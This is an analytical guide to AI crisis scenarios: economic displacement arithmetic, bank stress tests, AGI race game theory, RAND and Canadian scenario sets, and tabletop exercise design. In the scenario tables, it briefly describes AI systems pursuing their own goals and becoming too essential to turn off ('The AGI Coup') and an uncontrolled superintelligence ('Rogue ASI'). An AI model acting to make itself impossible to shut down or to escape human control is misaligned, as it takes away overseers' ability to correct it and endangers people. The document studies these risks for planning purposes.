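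Governments could also act as the brake. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Smith thinks AI is unlikely to crash the economy and that policymakers would know what to do if it did. The usual remedies for a shortage of spending are payments to households and lower interest rates. Citrini replies that lower rates won't make anyone hire a $180,000 product manager when an AI agent does the job for $200 a month. According to Yardeni Research (2026), Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, warned in a speech two days after Citrini's essay appeared that displacement would probably come before new jobs and that the Fed might be unable to counter the resulting unemployment.

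Both sides could be right, since payments can keep people spending and paying their mortgages without giving them work. If the money arrived in time, it would keep the layoffs from causing the financial crisis. In the memo, Congress is still arguing in June 2028, and federal revenue is 12% below projections because it depends so heavily on wage taxes. A finance ministry could test its own plans by rerunning the scenario with payments that start in autumn 2027.

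### Why speed matters more than the total

Unemployment depends on how quickly people lose their jobs compared with how quickly they find new ones. Let *u* be the extra unemployment caused by AI, as a percentage of the workforce. Each month, AI displaces a further *d* per cent of the workforce, and a fraction *f* of the people already out of work find jobs:

*u*(next month) = *u*(this month) + *d* − *f* × *u*(this month)

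Starting from zero, the extra unemployment after *T* months is:

*u*(*T*) = (*d*/*f*) × [1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*]

Suppose AI displaces 10% of workers in total and a tenth of the jobless find work each month. If the displacement is spread over ten years, *d* is 10/120, or about 0.08, and unemployment ends up about 0.8 percentage points higher. If it takes two years, *d* is 10/24, or about 0.42, and unemployment rises by nearly 4 percentage points.

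| 10% of workers displaced over | Rise if a tenth of the jobless find work each month | Rise if a twentieth do |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Five years | 1.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Two years | 3.8 points | 5.9 points |
| One year | 6.0 points | 7.7 points |

The right-hand column matters because finding work gets harder when many people with the same skills are looking at once. A fair comparison may therefore be 0.8 points for the slow case and 5.9 for the two-year case. The equation also leaves out people who give up looking and people who take worse jobs. Citrini's former product manager, for example, counts as employed, so a planner should track earnings as well as unemployment.

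The same equation gives a rough estimate of how quickly AI would have to displace workers to produce Citrini's headline figure of 10.2% US unemployment by June 2028. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, as HRD America reported that December. If a tenth of the jobless found work each month, AI would have to displace about 0.7% of the workforce every month, or 14% in 19 months. In a workforce of roughly 170 million, that is about 1.2 million people a month on top of ordinary layoffs. By comparison, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Fortune*.

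Shah's own numbers fall well short of this. In an interview covered by Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah sketched a scenario in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. If half of all workers are white-collar, those cuts would affect 2.5% of the workforce and add only 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Nearly all of the remaining increase would have to come from the recession and the financial crisis, the parts of the story that economists dispute most.

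This arithmetic also gives more weight to the objections about timing. Flight argues that new technologies spread slowly at first, then faster, then level off. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, gives the example of electrification, which American factories completed only in the 1940s. Even if Citrini's mechanism is right, spreading displacement over ten years instead of two removes almost four-fifths of the extra unemployment and would probably prevent the mortgage crisis.

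Flight argues that replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take far more computing power, and that if this made computing more expensive than people for some tasks, companies would stop automating them. This would be the natural brake that Citrini says is missing. Its strength depends on the supply of computing power. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), reports that the price of using certain advanced models had dropped by more than 99%. Demand would therefore have to grow very quickly to push costs back above wages.

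### What the labour data can settle

Flight also cited job advertisements for software engineers, which were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. This was fair evidence that a collapse had not begun, but weak evidence against the scenario, because Citrini's memo has layoffs starting in early 2026 but advertisements falling sharply only at the end of that year. The memo also has headline unemployment staying steady until 2027, so the 4.0% rate in November 2026 is compatible with it.

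Hiring is more revealing. Five days before the essay, another Fed governor, Michael Barr, described a labor market with job creation near zero and few dismissals, a "delicate balance" that a shock could upset (*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, 2026). By November hiring had stalled and US payrolls shrank by 6,000.

The clearest signs that AI is affecting employment are among young people. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers, although their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Stanford group's earlier work on payroll data, cited by Citi (2026), found that junior headcount fell while employers were still adding mid-career and senior staff. AI may not explain all of the gap, because Statistics Canada found that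 youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

If companies are mainly declining to hire beginners, *f* is falling for one group while *d* stays low. Unemployment then rises slowly, and the people hurt first are those least likely to have a mortgage. Citrini's chain depends on companies dismissing well-paid, mid-career people. For a bank or a finance ministry, layoffs among 45-year-old managers would therefore be a much more serious warning than a further fall in graduate hiring.

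### What moved the market

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones 1.7% on Monday 23 February. At least two other things could explain these falls. CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) mentions first that President Trump had raised a new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15% over the weekend. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* reports that IBM shares fell 13% after Anthropic described new programming abilities in Claude Code.

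Investors were also selling shares in these companies before the essay appeared. *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull* (Edwards, 2026) described the damage to software shares on 10 February. Two days later the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on fears about AI (Fortune, 2026), more than it fell on 23 February.

Some evidence suggests the essay had an effect. Traders cited it that day, and Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted at midday that the selling had moved from software into financial companies, the same order as in Citrini's chain. The S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before falling, but this delay doesn't favour either explanation because the tariff news and the essay were both out before trading began on Monday. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of how news about AI agents affects share prices, gives no separate result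 for 23 February because that day's news overlaps with the next day's.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The evidence hardly supports a stronger claim than "partly". The essay probably gave nervous investors a vivid reason to sell, but how much of the 1% fall it caused is unknown.

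Even a small effect matters to anyone publishing a scenario. Citrini opened its memo by calling it "a scenario, not a prediction", but the memo names real companies, gives their ticker symbols, and attributes invented headlines to Bloomberg and Reuters. Someone who sees one of those headlines in a screenshot won't see the disclaimer. *AI 2027* avoided part of this problem by inventing its companies, and publishers can also mark every invented document as fictional.

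Publishing a contrasting scenario at the same time would also help. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, by Bloch, soon took the same premise to the opposite ending, but Citrini's version had already spread without it. Investment firms should also say whether they would profit if the companies in their scenarios lost value, and authors should disclose any policy they favour. Within two days of publication, for example, Shah was calling for a tax on windfall gains from AI.

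Central banks have to be more careful, because investors may assume that an official scenario draws on confidential information. If a regulator names a lender in a scenario about failing loans, depositors might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Officials can publish the economic assumptions and keep the results for individual firms private until they have a remedy ready.

### Economists' own scenarios

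Unlike Citrini, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh build an explicit model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, and treat work as a collection of tasks that differ in complexity. As technology improves, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while investment in equipment raises them by making the remaining human work more valuable, so whether wages rise or fall depends on which happens faster.

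In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising indefinitely if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh simulate AGI arriving in 20 years and in 5 years, so speed matters in their work as well. But their model has no recessions, because everything produced is sold, and workers who lose out accept lower pay instead of becoming unemployed. The model is useful for thinking about wages and tax revenue after the transition, but it can't represent the two years of layoffs and missed mortgage payments that Citrini is worried about.

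Official bodies have mostly described scenarios more broadly. Barr sets out a gradual scenario, a "jobless boom" with widespread unemployment, and a scenario in which AI stalls. Barr thought the gradual scenario best fitted the research available in February 2026. In a Census Bureau survey, about 17% of US businesses reported using AI in December 2025, a far lower share than in surveys of mostly large companies.

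The stalled scenario deserves more attention from lenders. Barr cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and says that if AI disappoints, the main risk moves from workers to the financial system. A bank that has lent to both data centres and software companies could lose money on the data centres if AI fails and on the software companies if it succeeds. Testing only Citrini's scenario would miss the possible losses on data centres.

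The IMF exercise described by Barhoumi and colleagues brought economists and AI experts together in December 2025. It assumed rapid progress in AI and varied only how fast the technology spread over five years. In the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and slow-moving organisations hold adoption back. The UK government's set has no scenario like this, where AI advances quickly but spreads slowly. In "runaway diffusion", automation spreads quickly across services and industry, and more of the job losses come early. Because AI capability is the same in both scenarios, participants could see how the speed of adoption alone affects tax revenue and social insurance that depends on having a job.

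The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) also offers illustrative scenarios, but these concern how much AI raises productivity, so they are more useful for long-term budgeting than for crisis planning. The Bank of England's plans were closer to Citrini's subject. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the bank would war-game a severe AI shock and consider adding it to its stress tests of lenders.

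### Starting from the failure

In a financial stress test, a regulator describes a bad economy and banks calculate how much they would lose in it. Citrini's headline numbers would be familiar to the people who run these tests. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by a third and share prices fell by half, and all 22 banks kept more than the minimum capital. A test with those totals can still miss the danger, because the result depends on who loses their job and how lenders respond.

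The tests before 2008 missed the danger in this way. An IMF assessment of Iceland dated August 2008 reported that stress tests suggested a resilient banking system, and the country's three largest banks failed that October. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) explains such failures. Analysts had estimated their models on data from calm years and chosen shocks that were too mild. The models also largely ignored feedback, such as banks cutting their lending after a loss and so causing further losses. And banks look healthiest shortly before a crisis, when asset prices are high and few borrowers default, so a test that starts from their current accounts is most reassuring then. The paper concludes that such tests are poor at giving early warning in quiet times, though useful for managing a crisis that has begun.

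AI could recreate the first of these problems. Past recessions did relatively little damage to borrowers with high salaries and excellent credit records, so a model built on those recessions will classify their mortgages as safe. Raising unemployment to 12% in the model won't correct this if the model still assigns most job losses to people with small loans or none.

In a **reverse stress test**, a bank assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure, so it doesn't have to choose a shock first. British regulators have required large banks and insurers to run these tests since the financial crisis. The method resembles a pre-mortem, but the bank also uses its balance sheet to work out how large each cause would have to be.

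A hypothetical lender has $100 billion in mortgages and can lose $3 billion before it falls below its minimum capital. If it loses 30% of the value of each defaulted loan, it fails when 10% of its loans default. If a quarter of borrowers who lose their jobs default, 40% of its borrowers would have to lose their jobs for it to fail, so its managers might reasonably stop worrying.

They should instead look for conditions under which a smaller shock would make the lender fail. If people with specialised office skills stay out of work until their savings run out, perhaps half of them default, and the lender fails if 20% of borrowers lose their jobs. If many of them also sell houses in the same cities, the lender might lose 50% on each default. It then fails when 6% of its loans default, which happens if only 12% of borrowers lose their jobs.

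| Defaults among borrowers who lose their jobs | Loss on each default | Borrowers who must lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 12% |

The managers can then ask which employers and cities could see job losses on that scale within two years, and whether other lenders would be selling the same kinds of houses at the same time. A lender that recorded its customers' occupations only when it granted the loans, perhaps ten years ago, cannot answer the first question. It could start by finding out how many of its largest mortgages depend on salaries from software, consulting and finance.

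## Constructing a scenario of sudden geopolitical change

An economic crisis spreads through wages, sales and debts, while a geopolitical one depends much more on what a few governments and companies decide when they learn that a rival is ahead. To write a geopolitical scenario, planners list who can act, what each actor knows, how large the leader's advantage is, how long it will last, and what each actor would do on learning of it.

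### From a secret lead to a crisis

Suppose that in March 2028 an American company automates most of its AI research. It tells the White House and stops releasing its best models. The planning group fills in a table row for each actor who could change what happens next.

| Actor | What it knows in March | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| The American company | AI has tripled its pace of research | Keep this secret and ask for protection |
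| The White House | The company's own account, which nobody has checked | Send troops to guard the data centres |
| The Chinese government | The company has gone quiet and troops are guarding its buildings | Try to steal the model, or sabotage it |
| A Chinese AI company | It is six months behind the last public American model | Ask for more chips and fewer safety rules |
| An American ally | Only what the White House tells it | Ask for access to the model |

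The group then fills in the table again for April, because each action changes what the other actors know. For example, when the White House sends troops to prevent a theft, Beijing concludes that there is something worth stealing.

Planners need to estimate the size of the lead and its duration separately. If the American company starts six months ahead and works three times as fast as its rival, it makes 18 months' worth of ordinary progress by September while the rival makes six, so its lead grows from 6 months to 18. But if spies copy the model in June, the lead disappears after three months. The leader has a reason to use its lead quickly if it expects to lose it soon, and the rival has a reason to act early if it expects the lead to grow.

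### How beliefs can cause a break before any capability does

A scenario's crisis can begin before anyone has built a new weapon. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack to prevent it.

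Suppose China's leaders rate the harm of losing their nuclear deterrent at 100, and the harm they expect from American retaliation for sabotaging a data centre at 10. If the sabotage is certain to work, it makes sense to them once they put the chance of losing the deterrent above 10%. If it works only half the time, the threshold is 20%. A mistaken intelligence report that raised their estimate from 5% to 25% would be enough to justify sabotage in either case.

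James Fearon argues in the same collection that the true chance is very low. A country could not realistically test a strike meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and the rival could use decoys, vary its movements at random and keep its systems off networks. He is more worried that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, a scenario in which AI cancels nuclear deterrence is far-fetched, but it is much more plausible that a frightened government would believe it will. Planners should therefore ask who would present Fearon's argument to that government's leaders, and whether the leaders would listen.

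Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would make such mistakes less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a quick and fairly open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. The disagreement depends largely on whether competitors would be open about their progress, which seems doubtful because a company that is pulling ahead benefits most from secrecy.

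Some strategists want to use the fear of sabotage to stop any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would disable any project that threatened to give a rival one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an article in a RAND newsletter, compares this to a "hyperactive" version of mutually assured destruction, with a constant danger of pre-emptive action. Deterring the saboteurs would also be hard because, as Mueller points out, they could hide a cyberattack or covert sabotage, and nobody can credibly threaten to punish an unknown attacker.

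A fire at a data centre is a good branch point because the American government has to respond before it knows whether the fire was an accident. Planners can also run the scenario twice with the same AI capabilities but different intelligence reports. If the crisis happens in only one run, better information might prevent it.

### RAND's eight AGI worlds

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight possible results of such a race. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. After reviewing the literature, they drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with experts on AI and geopolitics, and revised them. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood.

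Scenarios can vary along two axes. The first is how centralised AGI development is, with either several developers or one clear leader. The second is the geopolitical outcome: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development.

| World | Developers | Outcome | What moves power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | US gains | Allies adopt AI quickly and jointly keep chips from rivals |
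| Cold War 2 | Several | Adversaries gain | China draws level, so the US loses its economic and military edge |
| The Wild Frontier | Many | Both weaken | Cheap AGI spreads to companies, criminals and radicals |
| The Corked Bottle | Several | Halted | An accident leads to a treaty, which both powers secretly evade |
| The New '90s | One | US gains | Washington controls AI directly, and rivals fall over a year behind |
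| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China gains | AI improves surveillance and central control, while democracies struggle with unemployment and disinformation |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | Both weaken | AI systems pursue their own goals and become too essential to turn off |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Halted | China fears permanent decline and may threaten Taiwan |

The second axis describes a result, so it can't explain why one world occurs rather than another. A single developer leads in both The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage, with opposite effects on the United States. The difference comes from other assumptions, including those about whether export controls work and whether AI suits authoritarian government. Pavel and colleagues list these assumptions after each story, and the lists are the most useful part of the report for a planner. They drew on assumption-based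 planning, a RAND method for identifying the assumptions behind a plan and watching for early signs that those assumptions are failing.

For example, the coalition of democracies depends on allies agreeing to withhold chips, because the United States doesn't control the whole supply chain. A planner could watch whether the allies' export rules are becoming more or less alike. The scenario also assumes that being first matters. If a country that copies quickly gets most of the benefit, America's lead is worth much less.

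Only two of the worlds start from something like a sudden break. The Corked Bottle starts with an AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure. Mushroom Cloud Computing starts when China concludes that it is losing permanently, which Pavel and colleagues compare with Japan's reasoning before it attacked Pearl Harbor. None of the worlds has dates, so a planner has to add the sequence of events.

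The set also has no separate world in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense. Pavel and colleagues mention this outcome but fold it into the first two worlds, reasoning that one side usually gains more. For a ministry in Ottawa or London, it may be the most important outcome.

### When racing is each side's best choice

The eight worlds don't explain why two governments would race if both feared the result. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, address this with a model of two countries. They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model has four variables:

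- ***A*:** what AGI is worth to the country that develops it first.
- ***B*:** what it is worth to the other country.
- ***x*:** the chance that a careful country still comes first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half.
- ***c*:** the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear if the country that accelerates is either one of them.

If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Accelerating is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, when:

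(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains from a better chance of winning. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. That is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16, which is more than the cost of 10.

| This country's average result | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
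| Careful | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerates | 66 | 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50. Each would have had 60 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't solve it because each country gains by breaking the promise.

If *c* rises to 20, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gets only 56, less than the 60 it gets by staying careful. Mutual restraint is then stable, meaning neither side gains by abandoning it alone. Restraint also becomes stable if *B* rises to 60, perhaps because the winner has to share the benefits, or if *x* rises to 0.4 because accelerating helps less.

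In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, for instance by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the model, this would help by making it less dangerous to come second, which would raise *B*.

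The model also implies that safety research could leave both countries worse off. If better techniques cut *c* from 20 to 10, the countries could move from mutual restraint, worth 60 to each, to a race worth 50. Planners who assume that safer AI always makes a race less likely should test that assumption.

Even with *c* at 20, a race remains possible. If one country accelerates, both bear the cost whatever the other does, and the other gets 24 by being careful or 40 by accelerating too. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice only if a country is more than 80% (16/20) sure that its rival will be careful too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, or ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

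In a second version, the countries keep investing until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI each year. Restraint is then stable when:

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

Here *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given year, *C* is what each country earns that year if both are careful, and *F* is what one earns by accelerating alone. With the original numbers, the term in square brackets is 6. Being careful might earn more each year than accelerating because customers trust the products. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the advantage needed to sustain restraint is only about 0.67 a year. If the chance is 50%, the advantage needed is 6. Restraint gets harder to maintain as AGI approaches, so an agreement that works in 2027 could fail in 2029 without either government changing its aims.

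### What the race model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many simplifications. They assume that the two countries value AGI equally, have the same information and judge the risks in the same way. They also assume that AGI is certain to arrive, that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one, that coming second brings no advantage, and that governments decide how fast their companies work.

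The value of coming first is especially uncertain. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and that this might sometimes fail. If it did, *A* might not be much larger than *B*, and neither side would have much reason to race, though a race could still start if they believed *A* was enormous.

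The countries in this model also can't attack each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which they can sabotage each other's progress. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side's best choice is sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the situation less stable. Since repetition is destabilizing in Root's model but helps cooperation under some conditions in Abraham and colleagues' model, planners shouldn't assume that two rivals will learn to trust each other through repeated contact alone.

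Root's last version adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to other actors. These could eventually give both countries a reason to cooperate on stopping that spread. In the earlier example, if *c* started at 10 and rose by 3 a year, it would pass the threshold of 16 after two years. The scenario then depends on whether AGI arrives before then. A serious accident could also raise *c* overnight, and so could plausibly cause a sudden agreement.

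### The Canadian exercise

Canada can't win this race or stop it, but would have to live with the result. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended a workshop in Ottawa on what AI could mean for national security by 2030. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) is the organisers' account of the workshop.

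They combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI, and three possibilities for who leads: many developers, two close rivals or a single developer. This gave 30 combinations. They chose five, favouring extreme ones that governments tend to neglect.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than today's, but more reliable | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
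| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | People gradually lose control of decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War between AI powers | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make it serve everyone |
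| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, at least if it arrives soon. They included two scenarios in which people do control one, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that. In Hypercompetition, neither power can be confident of defeating the other without serious damage to itself. The result might be stable, especially if each side's AI accurately advises its leaders that peace is in their interest.

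The set skips AGI, which they define as AI that matches people in most or all relevant cognitive abilities. They reason that AGI would turn into superintelligence almost immediately, because developers could run many fast copies of it. But even a few months of AGI would be long enough for a rival to discover the lead and decide what to do. Skipping AGI therefore removes much of the ambiguous period that worries Kreps.

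Precarious Precipice is therefore the best starting point for a scenario of sudden change. In it, AI may be one discovery away from AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Countries that adopt AI quickly leap ahead of others, which pushes everyone to use it before it is reliable. One side might also suddenly learn to track the other's mobile nuclear missiles. A planner could choose a date for any of these developments and then fill in the table of actors.

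The main recommendation was that governments start preparing now for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of this would justify preparing. They also report proposals for arms control between the leading AI powers, limits on AI in key military decisions, and agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation to prevent accidental escalation. Companies and governments would need checks to stop a single person or faction from taking control of powerful AI. The most ambitious proposal was that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

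Canada could not enforce most of this, but it could act on a more modest suggestion that other governments prepare the basis for agreements the United States and China could join later.

### Whether states act rationally and as one

All these exercises simplify how governments decide. The race models simplify the most, because each country in them is a single player that knows what it wants and chooses the best way to get it. Real leaders can misjudge their rivals, and different parts of a government want different things. Companies also make some of the most important decisions. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, without any government order, urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

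China may not be racing for AGI the way the models assume. CNAS describes China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one.

Suppose coming first rather than second is worth 30 to China and 80 to the United States, with *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 10 as before. If the United States is careful, China would gain 6 and lose 10 by accelerating, so it stays careful too. If the United States accelerates, China loses the 10 whatever it does and gains 6 by accelerating, so it follows. American officials who accelerated because they believed China was accelerating would then see China do so and conclude that they had been right.

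Events in 2025 and 2026 also fit poorly with the assumption of two players who each follow one strategy. Pavel and colleagues give a January 2025 US rule on AI exports as an example of a policy that could keep AI development centralised. By the time their report came out that July, a new administration had announced it would scrap the rule.

In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, *Axios* reported. But on 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's report on the draft shows that the government had several aims. The commerce ministry wanted to prevent misuse, but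 it also said most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and the draft exempted anything already public through open-source releases.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

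The published scenarios had some of these elements but not the combination. In Cold War 2, which RAND published more than a year before China's draft, both powers try to keep AI technology from each other, but there is little room for cooperation. The Corked Bottle includes an agreement, but it comes about only because of a major accident and is a formal treaty with international monitoring. In Authoritarian Advantage, China spreads its AI technology abroad to gain influence, whereas in October 2026 it proposed restricting some of that technology.

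CNAS came closest in August 2026, when it expected rivalry and a need for coordination at the same time. The UK government's scenario set would have to represent both with a single score for global cooperation.

These events are a weak test, however, because none of them was a sudden break. In a real crisis, a few people around each leader might take over, which would make governments behave more like single players, and those people might have less time to correct each other's mistakes. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" games, in which players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted responses too fast for the US government's normal procedures.

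Planners can reduce the problem by splitting each government into two or three actors with different aims and information. In the March 2028 scenario, China's foreign ministry might want to use the incident channel while its security ministry is certain the Americans are years ahead. In Washington, the White House might want to talk while the AI company refuses to let anyone describe its system. When the data centre catches fire, the group has to decide who calls Beijing, who answers, and whether either has the authority to say what their government has done.

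## Running a tabletop exercise on an AI crisis

In a tabletop exercise, a planning group can watch how people respond to a simulated crisis when they are short of time and each knows only part of the story. Discussion alone may not settle a question such as who would call Beijing after a data centre fire, because the answer depends on what several people do under those conditions.

RAND has run two-hour exercises on AI, under the name Infinite Potential, in a format called "The Day After". RAND had earlier used the format to study nuclear proliferation and then, in the 1990s, cyberwar, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* explains. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later put the total in the hundreds. Intelligence Rising, a longer game about an AI race, grew out of a role-playing exercise that researchers in Oxford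 and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games of it.

### Setting a question and choosing a format

Organisers should start with a question that players can answer through their actions. For example, if the benefits office lost the supplier of the AI that processes its claims, players could show who would order a return to manual processing, how long that person would wait, and whether anyone else would think it was their decision. Players can't work out how likely the supplier is to fail.

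RAND asks the same three questions in every Infinite Potential game: what the players had to judge, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans somebody should already have written.

The question largely settles the format. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe three.

| Format | Length | Who decides what happens next | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One to two hours | Nobody, or a script | Finding the main issues quickly, including online |
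| Tabletop exercise | Longer; Intelligence Rising averages about four and a half hours | Often a single facilitator | Teaching, and exploring how a situation might develop |
| Full-scale wargame | Days, after months or even a year of planning | Often a separate team of adjudicators | Complex interactions between many actors |

RAND calls its games tabletop exercises, but they work more like decision games. RAND writes the second half before play starts, so the players get the same news in the second hour whatever they decided in the first. RAND can learn from this what people would choose and what they would lack, but not what their choices would lead to. In Intelligence Rising, the players' choices do change the story, but only in ways the facilitator finds believable.

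RAND kept its games to two hours, with no preparation, so that it could repeat each one with many groups. Senior officials are also much more likely to give up two hours than a day. A day is worth asking for when the exercise is meant to explore how one side's actions would change another's, because that takes several rounds.

Organisers also have to decide how much of the game to govern with fixed rules. Intelligence Rising had none until 2019. Teams still write their own policy actions in free text, but each team now gets only two per turn. A government that wants a treaty, an export ban and a public inquiry has to leave one out, much as a real cabinet can deal with only so many issues at once. Fixed rules also make games easier to compare, but they build in the designers' beliefs about the world, which players may not notice. An office testing its own emergency plans for the first time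 probably needs no rules beyond a time limit and a list of who plays which role.

### Choosing players and roles

An Infinite Potential game has 10 to 16 players. In Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's scenarios, they act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate the person who holds the job. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and so has a natural reason to chair the discussion and demand a recommendation.

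Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report who took part in the four runs.

| Run | Current or former principals | Other current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government at these levels, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The report's findings about what players in every run wanted therefore combine the views of a group of officials with those of a group of mostly junior analysts. The agreement is still informative because the groups had different backgrounds. But only people from a particular department can show whether it knows its own legal powers.

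Outsiders are useful because an official who helped write the emergency plan may assume that it works, while an engineer from the AI supplier might know that the backup runs on the same servers. A benefits office, for example, could seat its head of operations, a Treasury official, the minister's adviser and someone from the supplier, and tell the supplier's player in a private note that the fault is worse than the company has admitted. If no player has a reason to withhold information, the group will probably share it faster than it would in a real crisis.

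Some roles are also hard to play. When an election in Intelligence Rising changed the party in the White House, even American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's. The facilitator could then give the role to someone else.

### Writing the opening and the new information

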